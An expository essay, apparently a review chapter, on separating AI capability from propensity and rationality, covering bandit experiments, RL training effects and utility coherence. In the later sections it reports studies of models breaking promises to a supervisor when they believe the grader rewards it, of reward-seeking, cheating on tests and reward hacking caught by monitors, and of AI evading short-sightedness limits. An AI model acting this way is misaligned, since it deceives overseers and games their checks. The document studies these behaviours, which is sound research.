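A tester can avoid estimating ability by using tasks so easy that a lack of ability can't explain a failure. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use this approach to measure what they call *propensities*. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

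They start from a standard model of ability tests, in which the probability of solving a problem is

σ(a × (θ − b)).

Here θ is the person's or machine's ability, b is the difficulty of the problem, and a determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More ability never hurts in this model. But one can have too much of a tendency as well as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

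σ(a × (θ − l)) × σ(a × (u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The result is also rescaled so that the highest probability is 1. Suppose an agent can have $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The expected payouts are $10, $15 and $5. An agent that is too cautious will take the $10, and a reckless one will go for the $500.

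One can measure how strong a tendency is by varying how much money the agent loses by following it. Even a slight preference for red will make an agent choose a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $101, but only a strong preference will make it choose red when the blue pot holds $200. Any model can tell which sum is larger, so choosing the smaller one is unlikely to be a failure of arithmetic.

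Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies: preference for a colour, attitude to risk, sociability, and willingness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Their estimates of these tendencies from one set of questions predicted behaviour on another. Tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone, so the estimates of tendencies were not just another measure of capability. The result is less informative about tendencies models have without such prompts.

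Effort would be difficult to measure in the same way. A trivial choice can reveal a preference for red, but an agent can't stop too soon on a task that anyone can do in a moment. To see whether an agent keeps checking, measuring or searching, a tester needs a task long enough for these to matter, and the agent may also fail such a task because it lacks an ability.

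## How gradient training changes ability and its use

A tester who has only a finished agent must estimate what that agent could have done, but training makes it possible to compare the same model before and after. If the model scores higher after training that gave it no new ability, the earlier version was using its abilities poorly. It is hard to tell whether training added an ability, because the same procedure can both add abilities and improve the use of existing ones.

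### One number for two kinds of improvement

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times and a grader gives each attempt a reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts with higher-than-usual rewards more likely and the others less likely. It can change any weight, and its only objective is to increase the expected reward.

Suppose agent B, from the invoice example, is in training. Its first pass gets 70 of the 100 invoices right. It makes a second pass with probability q, and a second pass corrects a share s of the 30 mistakes. Its expected return is

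70 + 30 × q × s.

Here s measures ability and q measures its use. If q starts at 0.1 and s at 2/3, the return is 72. Raising q by 0.01 would add 0.2 to the return, while raising s by 0.01 would add only 0.03, so training strengthens the habit of checking more than the skill. Once q has reached 0.9, raising s by 0.01 adds 0.27, and training strengthens the skill more. If agent B never made a second pass, its return would not depend on s, and training on return would not improve its checking.

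No single weight in a real network stands for q or s. Many weights probably affect both, so one update can make the agent better at checking and more inclined to check. In the forum post *Puria's Shortform* (2026), Puria describes training as making an agent more skilled at a highly rewarded behaviour and also strengthening the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations.

The pattern of weight changes doesn't show which kind of improvement took place. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites analyses in which reinforcement learning changed only a small share of a model's weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that one simple component dominates the changes, a matrix that can be generated from a single row and a single column. These findings don't establish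 that training only redirected abilities the model already had, because a new rule may also take little space. Nor would a change to many weights establish that the model gained a new ability, since a change of habit may involve many weights too.

Engineers can design training to separate some of what a model learns. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect when a model cheated on a task, confined what it learned from those attempts to a designated set of weights, and deleted those weights after training. The model still learned the intended task but cheated much less, even in ways the monitor could not detect. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, and they separated cheating from honest work rather than ability from its use. Still, they show that researchers have to build such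 a division into the training. Otherwise, researchers have to compare what models do before and after training.

### The knowing-doing gap

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights (2B, 9B and 27B). Their main task was a *multi-armed bandit*, in which the model faces 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the model isn't told. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Always pressing the button with the best rewards so far may mean never finding the best one overall, but continuing to try others wastes presses on bad ones.

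The *upper-confidence-bound* rule, or UCB, balances the two. It gives each button a value equal to its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks with each press of that button, and the agent presses the button with the highest value. In the worked examples that Schmied and colleagues wrote for training, the bonus after n presses is √(1/n). A button that has averaged 0.6 over four presses has a value of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. One that paid 0.4 on its only press has a value of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The agent presses the second button next, because one press is weak evidence of how good it is. An unpressed button has an infinite value, so the agent begins by trying each button once.

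To measure the knowing-doing gap, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B play 64 games and told it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the values and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest value in its calculation really had the highest value, even if the model made small arithmetic errors. They called an action greedy if the model chose the highest-valued button among those it had already tried when a different button was best.

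In the paper's main analysis, the model reasoned correctly in 87% of cases. When it did, it took the greedy action 58% of the time and the best action only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%, and an appendix puts the share of correct reasoning at 89%. The 58% may instead be a share of all actions, since the paper describes the 87% as the sum of a table row. Greedy actions would then make up 58/87, or 67%, of those that followed correct reasoning. Whichever figures are right, the model was more than twice as likely to take the greedy action as the best one.

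Under these definitions, a greedy mistake is possible only while some button remains untried. Once the model has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best button overall, and choosing it counts as the best action. So in every greedy mistake, the model had worked out that it should press a new button and then pressed one it had already tried.

The models also explored little in ordinary play. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them in 50 presses, and the two larger models tried 65%. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried 45%. The models rarely tried a new button after about the tenth press. The 2B model also repeated whatever action appeared most often in the record, even when that action earned little reward. When one action filled the record, the 2B model chose it 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model.

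### What training changed in Gemma

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning on reasoning the models wrote themselves. They measured *regret*, the reward a player loses by not pressing the best button every time, and how many of the buttons the models tried.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Training the 2B and 9B models on reward | Lower regret for both; the 2B model tried 12% more of the ten buttons |
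| Adding a bonus of 1 for each new button during training | Share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%; regret fell further |
| Training on examples of UCB play | Regret about equal to UCB's |
| Making the model press every button once at the start | Largest improvement among the exploration methods; the 27B model came close to UCB |

When trained on reward alone, the 2B model tried fewer buttons after 10,000 updates than before, and only later tried more. This may be because pressing the best familiar button was at first the easiest way to raise the return. The bonus helped because it rewarded exploration directly, but it also changed the goal. A model that gets a point for each new button has a reason to press it even if its estimate of the button's own reward is low.

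Training on examples of UCB play brought regret down to UCB's level whether or not the examples included the calculations. A model trained only on the button presses may have learned when to try a new button without learning why, so its lower regret doesn't show which part of the earlier failure the training repaired. Doubling the limit on reasoning during training from 256 to 512 tokens brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. Some of the 2B model's earlier failures were probably due to having too few tokens to reason with, which is a limit on ability.

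The cause of the improvement is less clear in a second game, noughts and crosses. Against an opponent that moved at random, training raised the 2B model's average result from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a strong search program, the average rose from −0.95 to 0. When the researchers stopped listing the legal moves in the prompt, the trained model's average against the random opponent was only 0.45. The model could have worked out the legal moves from the board but did so unreliably, so part of its success depended on being given the list.

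Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the untrained 27B model but report regret and exploration for the trained 2B and 9B models. A direct test would give the same model the UCB calculation before and after training and check whether it acted on correct reasoning more often afterward. The models are also small by current standards, and the study did not include the strongest models of its time.

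### A failure of rationality or of execution

If the written calculation records what Gemma believed, Gemma believed that one button served its goal best and pressed another, which fits the definition of instrumental irrationality. But the calculation may have had little influence on which button it pressed. Gemma wrote the calculation because the prompt required it, and the final choice may have come from a habit of naming whichever button had done well so far. The fault would then lie in execution, because Gemma's plan was correct but did not determine its action.

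Random slips don't explain the pattern. They would rarely land on the best familiar button out of ten, but about three-quarters or more of the wrong presses that followed correct reasoning were greedy, meaning they landed on that button.

Lack of ability is also a poor explanation, at least for the larger models. Pressing a new button takes no more skill than pressing an old one, and the 27B model played nearly as well as UCB once it had been made to try every button. It also explored more when the options were labelled with numbers instead of colours, trying almost 90% of ten options rather than 65%. A model that can explore numbered options can explore coloured ones, so most of this failure looks like poor use of an ability the model had.

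Greedy play may not always have been a mistake. In the games with twenty buttons, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB after 50 presses. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game's short length, since UCB spends 20 of its 50 presses trying each button once. But the prompt told the models how many presses they had, so a player who wanted the highest total was right to explore less than UCB does. With ten buttons, the models' greediness did reduce their reward. And in the test of the gap, the model was told to act on the UCB values, so a greedy choice went against its instructions even where it would have earned more reward.

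A tester could separate belief from execution by giving the model a finished table of values and asking which button has the highest value. If the model names the right button but presses another during play, its calculation is not guiding its action. If it then acts correctly after a reminder to follow its own calculation, the reminder has done little more than connect the calculation to the action.

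### Success in one attempt and in many

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In this method, a program checks the model's final answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running the code the model wrote. Developers use it widely to train reasoning models.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

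1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose an untrained model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model's success rate is four times the untrained model's. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

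Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but their untrained versions overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, an untrained model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, success in a single attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success in 256 attempts fell. The untrained models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could, and they also assigned a high probability to the trained versions' solutions. The researchers conclude that training mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

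Lucky guesses could inflate the untrained models' results, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The untrained model had produced at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems that it had rarely solved. Guessing is an even less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

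Pass@k can also detect added ability. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called *distillation*, did better than its untrained version at every number of attempts. This makes it less likely that pass@k favours untrained models just because their answers vary more. Yue and colleagues also made a trained model's answers as varied as the untrained model's, but this closed only part of the gap between them.

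Training can make a model lose some solutions as well as make others more reliable. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this that resembles the replicator equation from biology, in which a type becomes more common when its fitness is above a certain level, usually the population's average. Suppose a model uses two methods, one that gives correct answers on 90% of problems and another that does so on 60%. The second method will become rarer even though it usually works. If it was the only method that worked on a few unusual problems, the model will stop solving them. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces* proposes addressing this before reinforcement learning begins, by training the model on more varied worked examples.

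*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), one of the replies to Yue and colleagues, argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its untrained version if the problems follow a curriculum. Earlier successes make this plausible. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves began with random moves and came to beat the best human players, so most of their skill must have come from the reward. Yue and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusion to current methods for language models. They tested open models of up to 32 billion weights and did not settle whether models trained for much longer would overtake the untrained ones.

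The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability only if it would succeed reliably under some suitable conditions. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts doesn't meet that standard unless something else picks out the right answer. If training raises its success rate to 90%, the model has gained a capability on their account, but Yue and colleagues would say it could already produce the solution before training. Yue and colleagues' standard can't allow unlimited attempts, though, since, as they acknowledge, a program that typed at random would eventually type a correct proof.

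The two standards also give different results on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an untrained model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. Training has therefore given the model a practical ability to complete the task by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. Yue and colleagues used problems short enough for untrained models to solve occasionally, so their results don't rule out such gains on longer tasks.

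They also estimate how much potential training leaves unused by subtracting a trained model's success rate in one attempt from its untrained version's success rate in 256 attempts. The difference was more than 40 percentage points for all six training algorithms they compared. Like the goal-directedness formula, this compares what a model does with an estimate of what it could do. But the estimate of what it could do is generous, because the model would have to recognise the right answer among its 256 attempts, and in the test the checking program did this for it. A fairer estimate would be the untrained model's success rate when it has to choose among its own answers.

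### Measuring loss against the best possible action

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a direct measure of how rationally a trained agent acts. It compares each action with the best one available. The *rational value loss* of action a in state s is

Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a).

- Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on, in the environment where people use it.
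- a° is the perfectly rational action, the one with the highest such total.

Suppose an agent gets −1 point for each step on a grid and the goal is 11 steps away. A step towards the goal leads to a total of −11. A step away leads to −13, because the agent has to undo it, so the loss is 2. The agent's *rational value risk* is the sum of its expected losses over a whole episode.

Nobody can measure this risk directly before people use the agent, so Qian and colleagues also define an average loss over the episodes of training. They call the difference between the two the *rational risk gap*, and divide it into a part due to changes in the environment and a part due to how well the agent generalises from its training. For an episode of H steps, the part due to the environment is at most

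L × H × (difference in starting states) + L × (M + 1) × H² × (difference in how the environment responds).

Here L limits how sharply an action's value can change between nearby states, and M limits how fast differences between the two environments can build up. The differences are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Because of the factor H², doubling the length of an episode quadruples the possible effect of a change in how the environment responds.

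The limit on the other part depends on how flexible the agent's value functions are. A very flexible set of functions can fit chance features of training that don't recur. Longer training shrinks one of the terms in this limit but not all of them.

Qian and colleagues tested these ideas with a standard learning algorithm, the deep Q-network, in two small simulated worlds. In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In Cliff Walking, it crosses a grid while trying not to step off a cliff. The simulator replaced between 0% and 70% of the agent's actions with random ones during training, and none during testing. The rational risk gap was larger when more training actions were random, which made the training world differ more from the test.

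Methods that limit flexibility reduced the gap. One such method, ℓ2 regularisation, penalises large weights. At its best setting, it lowered the average gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. Each average comes from only five runs. The Taxi result is uncertain because the gaps without the penalty had a wide spread (22.9). Varying the training environment also reduced the gap in both worlds.

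The gap compares an agent's losses in two environments, so a small gap does not show that the agent is rational. An agent that loses 100 points per episode both in training and afterwards has a gap of zero. Lowering the gap is useful because it makes behaviour in training a better guide to later behaviour, but the later losses measure how far the agent falls short of the best actions.

Even those losses combine rationality with capability, because the standard is the best action in the true environment, regardless of what the agent can see, remember or calculate. A taxi agent that can't tell where its passenger is will have a high loss however sensibly it searches. A lay summary of *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* lists deficiencies of the model and algorithm as one of the two main sources of irrational behaviour. Many such deficiencies are missing abilities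 under the definitions used for agents A and B.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge the subjective standard but chose this objective one. They argue that examining the capabilities of large models may be intractable, and that an agent's behavior is what matters to the people around it. Their choice is reasonable for someone deciding whether to let a taxi agent on the road, but the objective standard doesn't help someone deciding whether to give the agent better sensors or teach it to use the ones it has.

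One measure in their paper comes closer to separating the two. The true values are often unknown, so they suggest using values estimated by a learning algorithm instead. If these are the agent's own estimates, the loss measures how far its choices depart from what it expects to be best. Suppose turning left is really worth 9 and turning right 4, and two agents both turn right.

| | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Loss by the agent's own estimates | True loss |
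|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with wrong estimates | 5 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent with correct estimates | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The agent with wrong estimates chose well given what it had learned, while the one with correct estimates has a knowing-doing gap. Qian and colleagues present this version only as a practical substitute for the true loss, but using it alongside the true loss would be more informative than using either alone. The two together would still not show why the first agent's estimates were wrong. It might have had too little experience, or had enough and learned badly from it.

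### Skilful pursuit of another goal

All these measures assume that the agent is pursuing the reward the tester has in mind. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to play a game in which it was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it had learned to go right rather than to collect coins. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

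Under Qian and colleagues' measure, running past the coin counts as a large loss and is therefore irrational, but it is the right action for an agent that aims to reach the right-hand end. The agent could have collected the coin but didn't, so it could also fail a test of how fully it used its abilities to pursue the coin. To tell misgeneralisation from poor use of ability, a tester would have to find out which goal best explains the agent's behaviour across many levels.

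Language models can learn a more general substitute for the intended goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model trying to please its grader acts the same as one trying to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs under which the two would act differently.

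The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

(rate of double quotation marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the users prefer them).

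A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the model could not simply copy behaviour from them. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones on average, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. In a separate test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

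| | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed would earn reward. It was clearly able to be honest, since it usually was when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Neither inability nor carelessness explains why it broke its promise when it believed otherwise. If its goal was to please the grader, it was choosing suitable means, and a tester who assumed that it aimed to keep its word would mistake the effective pursuit of a different goal for irrationality.

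In another experiment in the study, GPT-OSS-120B's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the model was trained to cheat on tests. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes cheating from reward-seeking. A boat in a racing game that goes in circles to collect points is exploiting its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that refrains from cheating only because it expects the grader to notice is still seeking reward. It behaves exactly as its developers wanted, so an ordinary test of rationality or honesty would not reveal a problem.

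Reinforcement learning does not seem to produce reward-seeking in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The results may differ because of the models, the length of training or the tasks. The o3 result therefore has not yet been shown to hold for training on reward in general.

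Reward-seeking also makes it harder to estimate how much of its ability an agent uses. A model that tries hardest when it expects a grade may show its full ability in a test and use less of it in ordinary work. It would then seem to use its ability poorly for the user's goal, even though it was using it well for its own. A tester could look for this by giving the model the same task with and without signs of grading. But Højmark and colleagues warn that models can recognise such comparisons as tests, which is why they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

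### Which habits training spreads

Reward-seeking has an advantage over narrower habits because it can raise the return in many tasks. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, even a habit that is very rare at first can come to dominate if training is varied enough.

Training in more environments could favor habits that help everywhere over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 updates and splits them evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, 1,000 updates can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them. With 1,000 environments, only 10 updates can. In either case, all 10,000 can reinforce a habit that helps in every environment.

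Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more formal account. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

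Checking an answer and trying an unfamiliar option also work across many environments, so the same reasoning suggests that varied training should lead agents to use these strategies more widely. This would partly support the convergent rationality thesis, which holds that more capable agents tend to become more rational. But training reinforces these habits only where they raise the return. Gemma's 2B model explored less during the first part of its training.

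Training can also strengthen habits that don't increase reward. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward. If a model favours one of them at the start, training can strengthen that preference, because each success reinforces all the behaviour that led to it. An agent that checks its answers three times when once would do may therefore become more wasteful in training, provided the extra checks don't reduce its reward. If a tester later penalises computing time, the same habit will count as a failure to use resources well.

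## Whether more capable models choose more rationally

If training strengthens good habits whenever they increase reward, more capable models may also use their abilities better. Some writers on AI safety have argued that this must happen in any sufficiently capable system. Others have tested the idea by comparing models of different capability.

### The convergent rationality thesis

The machine learning researcher David Krueger proposed the convergent rationality thesis in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019). The thesis is that capable systems will become more rational even if nobody designs them to, and Krueger thought it lay behind many disagreements about the dangers of AI. He called a system rational if it chooses actions by how well their consequences serve its goal. This definition is close to instrumental rationality, but it puts more weight on whether the system considers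 every available means.

Krueger's example is a program that learns to sort data into classes as accurately as possible. Some of the data are ambiguous, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. The program could reach 100% accuracy by replacing its test data with examples of a single class. In his experience, ordinary classifiers don't do this even when they have the opportunity. If a strong version of the thesis is true, they would start to do it given enough capacity and enough pressure from training.

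There are several possible explanations for why the classifier doesn't tamper with its data, as there were for agent B's early stop in the invoice example. Krueger suggests that it may not know about this strategy, may not care about it, or may be irrationally blind to it. Only the last is a failure of rationality, so a classifier that began to tamper with its data might have learned something new without becoming more rational.

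There are three main arguments for the thesis. The first is that rational agents are fitter. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility can lose out to one whose preferences satisfy them, so competition should favour rational agents. Krueger finds this argument fairly weak, because real agents have limited information and computing power, and people have done well while remaining quite irrational.

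A second argument is that the simplest way to solve a complicated task may be to run a process that searches for actions that achieve a goal. If so, training on hard enough tasks will tend to produce such a process, whether or not the developers wanted one. Krueger thinks this is broadly right.

The third is that an agent able to examine its own reasoning will remove the faults it finds. A commenter on Krueger's post imagines an agent that is perfectly rational except that its programmers made it permanently certain that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). If this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to make the successor permanently certain too, because it expects any competent reasoner to conclude that 51 is prime, so the successor can discover the mistake. But the argument works only if the agent is already rational enough to design a good successor. Krueger makes the same objection to Steve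 Omohundro's well-known 2008 paper, in which he argued that AI systems will tend to become more rational.

Krueger's main reason for doubt is that developers seem able to choose how rational a system is. They can make it consider only immediate rewards, or give it a false model of its surroundings that it can't revise. He suspects that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes improve themselves but keep some of their limits, because an agent may be unable to endorse reasoning very different from its own. Another commenter saw no systematic force and expected a changing system to be as likely to drift in one direction as in another. Krueger replied that selection among many systems could supply such a force even if no single system changed on its own.

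He also thought that intelligence and rationality are only loosely correlated in people. Larger studies have since put the correlation between .5 and .7, which moderately supports the thesis if findings about people also apply to machines.

The disagreement matters because some proposals for AI safety rely on keeping a capable system irrational in some respect, for example by making it short-sighted. If the thesis is true, the system may get around the restriction. Krueger recalled an agent with no memory that learned to store information in its surroundings, though he could not find the source. A developer who relies on short-sightedness therefore needs good evidence against the thesis, not just a lack of proof for it.

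Later versions of OpenAI's o3 gave more weight to what they believed their grader rewarded, which is the closest evidence for the strong version. Like the tampering classifier, they put the measure of success ahead of the task. But the same test found no such effect in Olmo 3, so capable models don't always develop this way.

### What a strong correlation would settle

Most comparisons of models test whether rationality and capability scores rise together, which is a weaker claim than Krueger's thesis. Even a perfect correlation would not make the two the same property, because an agent like B would still be possible, and someone might build one with different training.

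A strong correlation between capability and rationality would make a separate rationality score less useful. If the two scores correlate at 0.9 across models, someone who knows a model's capability can predict its rationality with a typical error 44% as large as it would be otherwise, since √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. At a correlation of 0.99, the figure is 14%, and few people would run a separate rationality test. People might still run one at 0.9, especially if a model much less rational than its capability suggests could do a lot of damage.

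Richard Ren and colleagues proposed a check of this kind for AI safety benchmarks in 2024. They combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into one general capability score and calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. When the correlation is high, scores on the benchmark will probably improve as models become more capable, whether or not anyone works on safety. Researchers can apply the same check to a proposed test of rationality.

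A low correlation between a rationality benchmark and capability is harder to interpret than a high one, because the benchmark may measure something distinct from capability or may only be unreliable. A tester should first check that the benchmark gives the same model about the same score when run twice.

### How coherent preferences rise with capability

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that more capable language models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. They then asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order and used the 20 answers to estimate how likely the model was to prefer one outcome to the other. Because there are 124,750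 possible pairs, they tested only about 9,000, concentrating on those where the model's preference looked close.

They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. For example, if a kayak has an average utility of 1.0 and a coffee mug 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is Φ(0.8/0.71) = Φ(1.13), or 87%. The model should choose the kayak about 87 times out of 100.

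If a model has no stable ranking, no set of utilities will fit its answers well. The researchers tested the fit by predicting choices they had left out when fitting the utilities. The predictions were right for 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Circular preferences appeared in about 2.5% of GPT-4o's sampled triples and 33% of the random program's.

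Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models and correlated several measures of coherence with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| How often the fitted utilities predict left-out choices | 0.756 |
| Gap between the utility of a gamble and the average utility of its prizes | −0.874 |
| Gap between the utility of a first step and the utility of what it leads to | −0.556 |
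| How often the model names its highest-utility option in a free answer | 0.873 |
| Average confidence in a choice | 0.800 |
| Frequency of circular preferences (logarithm) | −0.787 |

The negative figures are for measures on which a lower score is better, so more capable models did better on every measure. The last two figures come from the paper's first version. Some of the others changed between versions; the figure for gambles, for example, went from −0.909 to −0.874.

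The second row tests whether a model values a gamble at its expected utility. This takes some arithmetic, so it isn't surprising that the measure follows capability closely. The researchers also used gambles with no stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the next presidential election. The value of a Democratic win should depend on who the candidate might be. The correlation for these gambles was weaker, at −0.676 in the second version of the paper.

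The third row is based on two-step stories. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. A model that values promotion should value hard work accordingly. The weaker correlation suggests that linking means to ends depends less on general knowledge than the abilities measured in the other rows, though this measure may also be noisier.

The test in the fourth row comes closest to measuring whether a model acts on its preferences. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still only answering a question, so the result shows that two ways of asking about a preference agree. A model could pass without making any effort to get what it said it preferred.

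### What forced choices leave out

A forced choice has no option for indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers presented each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a model that answered "A" both times had chosen each outcome once, and they recorded this as an even split.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model picks the same letter regardless of the order of the options, it is expressing indifference between them. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it showed a clear preference when they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000. For many models, averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices.

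This is good evidence that the fixed answers come from weak preferences and not from confusion. But averaging also leaves out an inconsistency that other tests would count. The order of two options does not affect their value, so a model whose choice depends on the order would fail a test that treats any effect of wording as an error. Counting this effect would make every model look less coherent, and it would probably strengthen the correlation with capability, because more capable models show the effect less often.

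Forced-choice studies of people and models are often criticized for showing only what someone says in an experiment, not what they would do elsewhere. The researchers tested part of this criticism by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing, changing the option labels and placing questions after long passages of code. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings each time. Both models are fairly capable, though, so these checks don't show whether weaker models' rankings are as stable.

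The results also do not show that the preferences would stay the same if the model's role changed. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its rankings as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its rankings as Donald Trump. Following the instruction was reasonable, but the result means that a utility function describes a model in a particular role and may no longer apply if a developer gives the model a different one.

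A model's choices can also be coherent with each other but conflict with what it says. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but according to the researchers, it may deny valuing people in one country more than those in another if asked directly. If a single ranking fits all its choices, a coherence score will miss this conflict.

The most serious problem with using these results to compare rationality with capability is that a weak model may not understand the questions. A model that doesn't know what a national carbon tax is can't have a stable preference about one, and its answers will look random even if it makes perfect use of what it knows. The comparison with a random program shows that GPT-4o's preferences are not noise, but not why the small models' preferences are noisier. A tester could ask the small models factual questions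 about the same pairs, such as which of two outcomes affects more people. If their factual answers were steady and their preferences were not, a lack of understanding would be a less likely explanation.

### The trouble with few and related models

With 23 models, a correlation of 0.756 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.89 if the models are independent, but they are not. The paper's appendix lists 33 models (more than the 23 in the main text), all from seven developers; 14 are Qwen models and nine are Llama models. If the sample were equivalent to only seven independent models, the interval would be about 0.01 to 0.96. That is too wide, because large and small models in the same family differ a good deal, but the true uncertainty is probably well above what the first interval implies.

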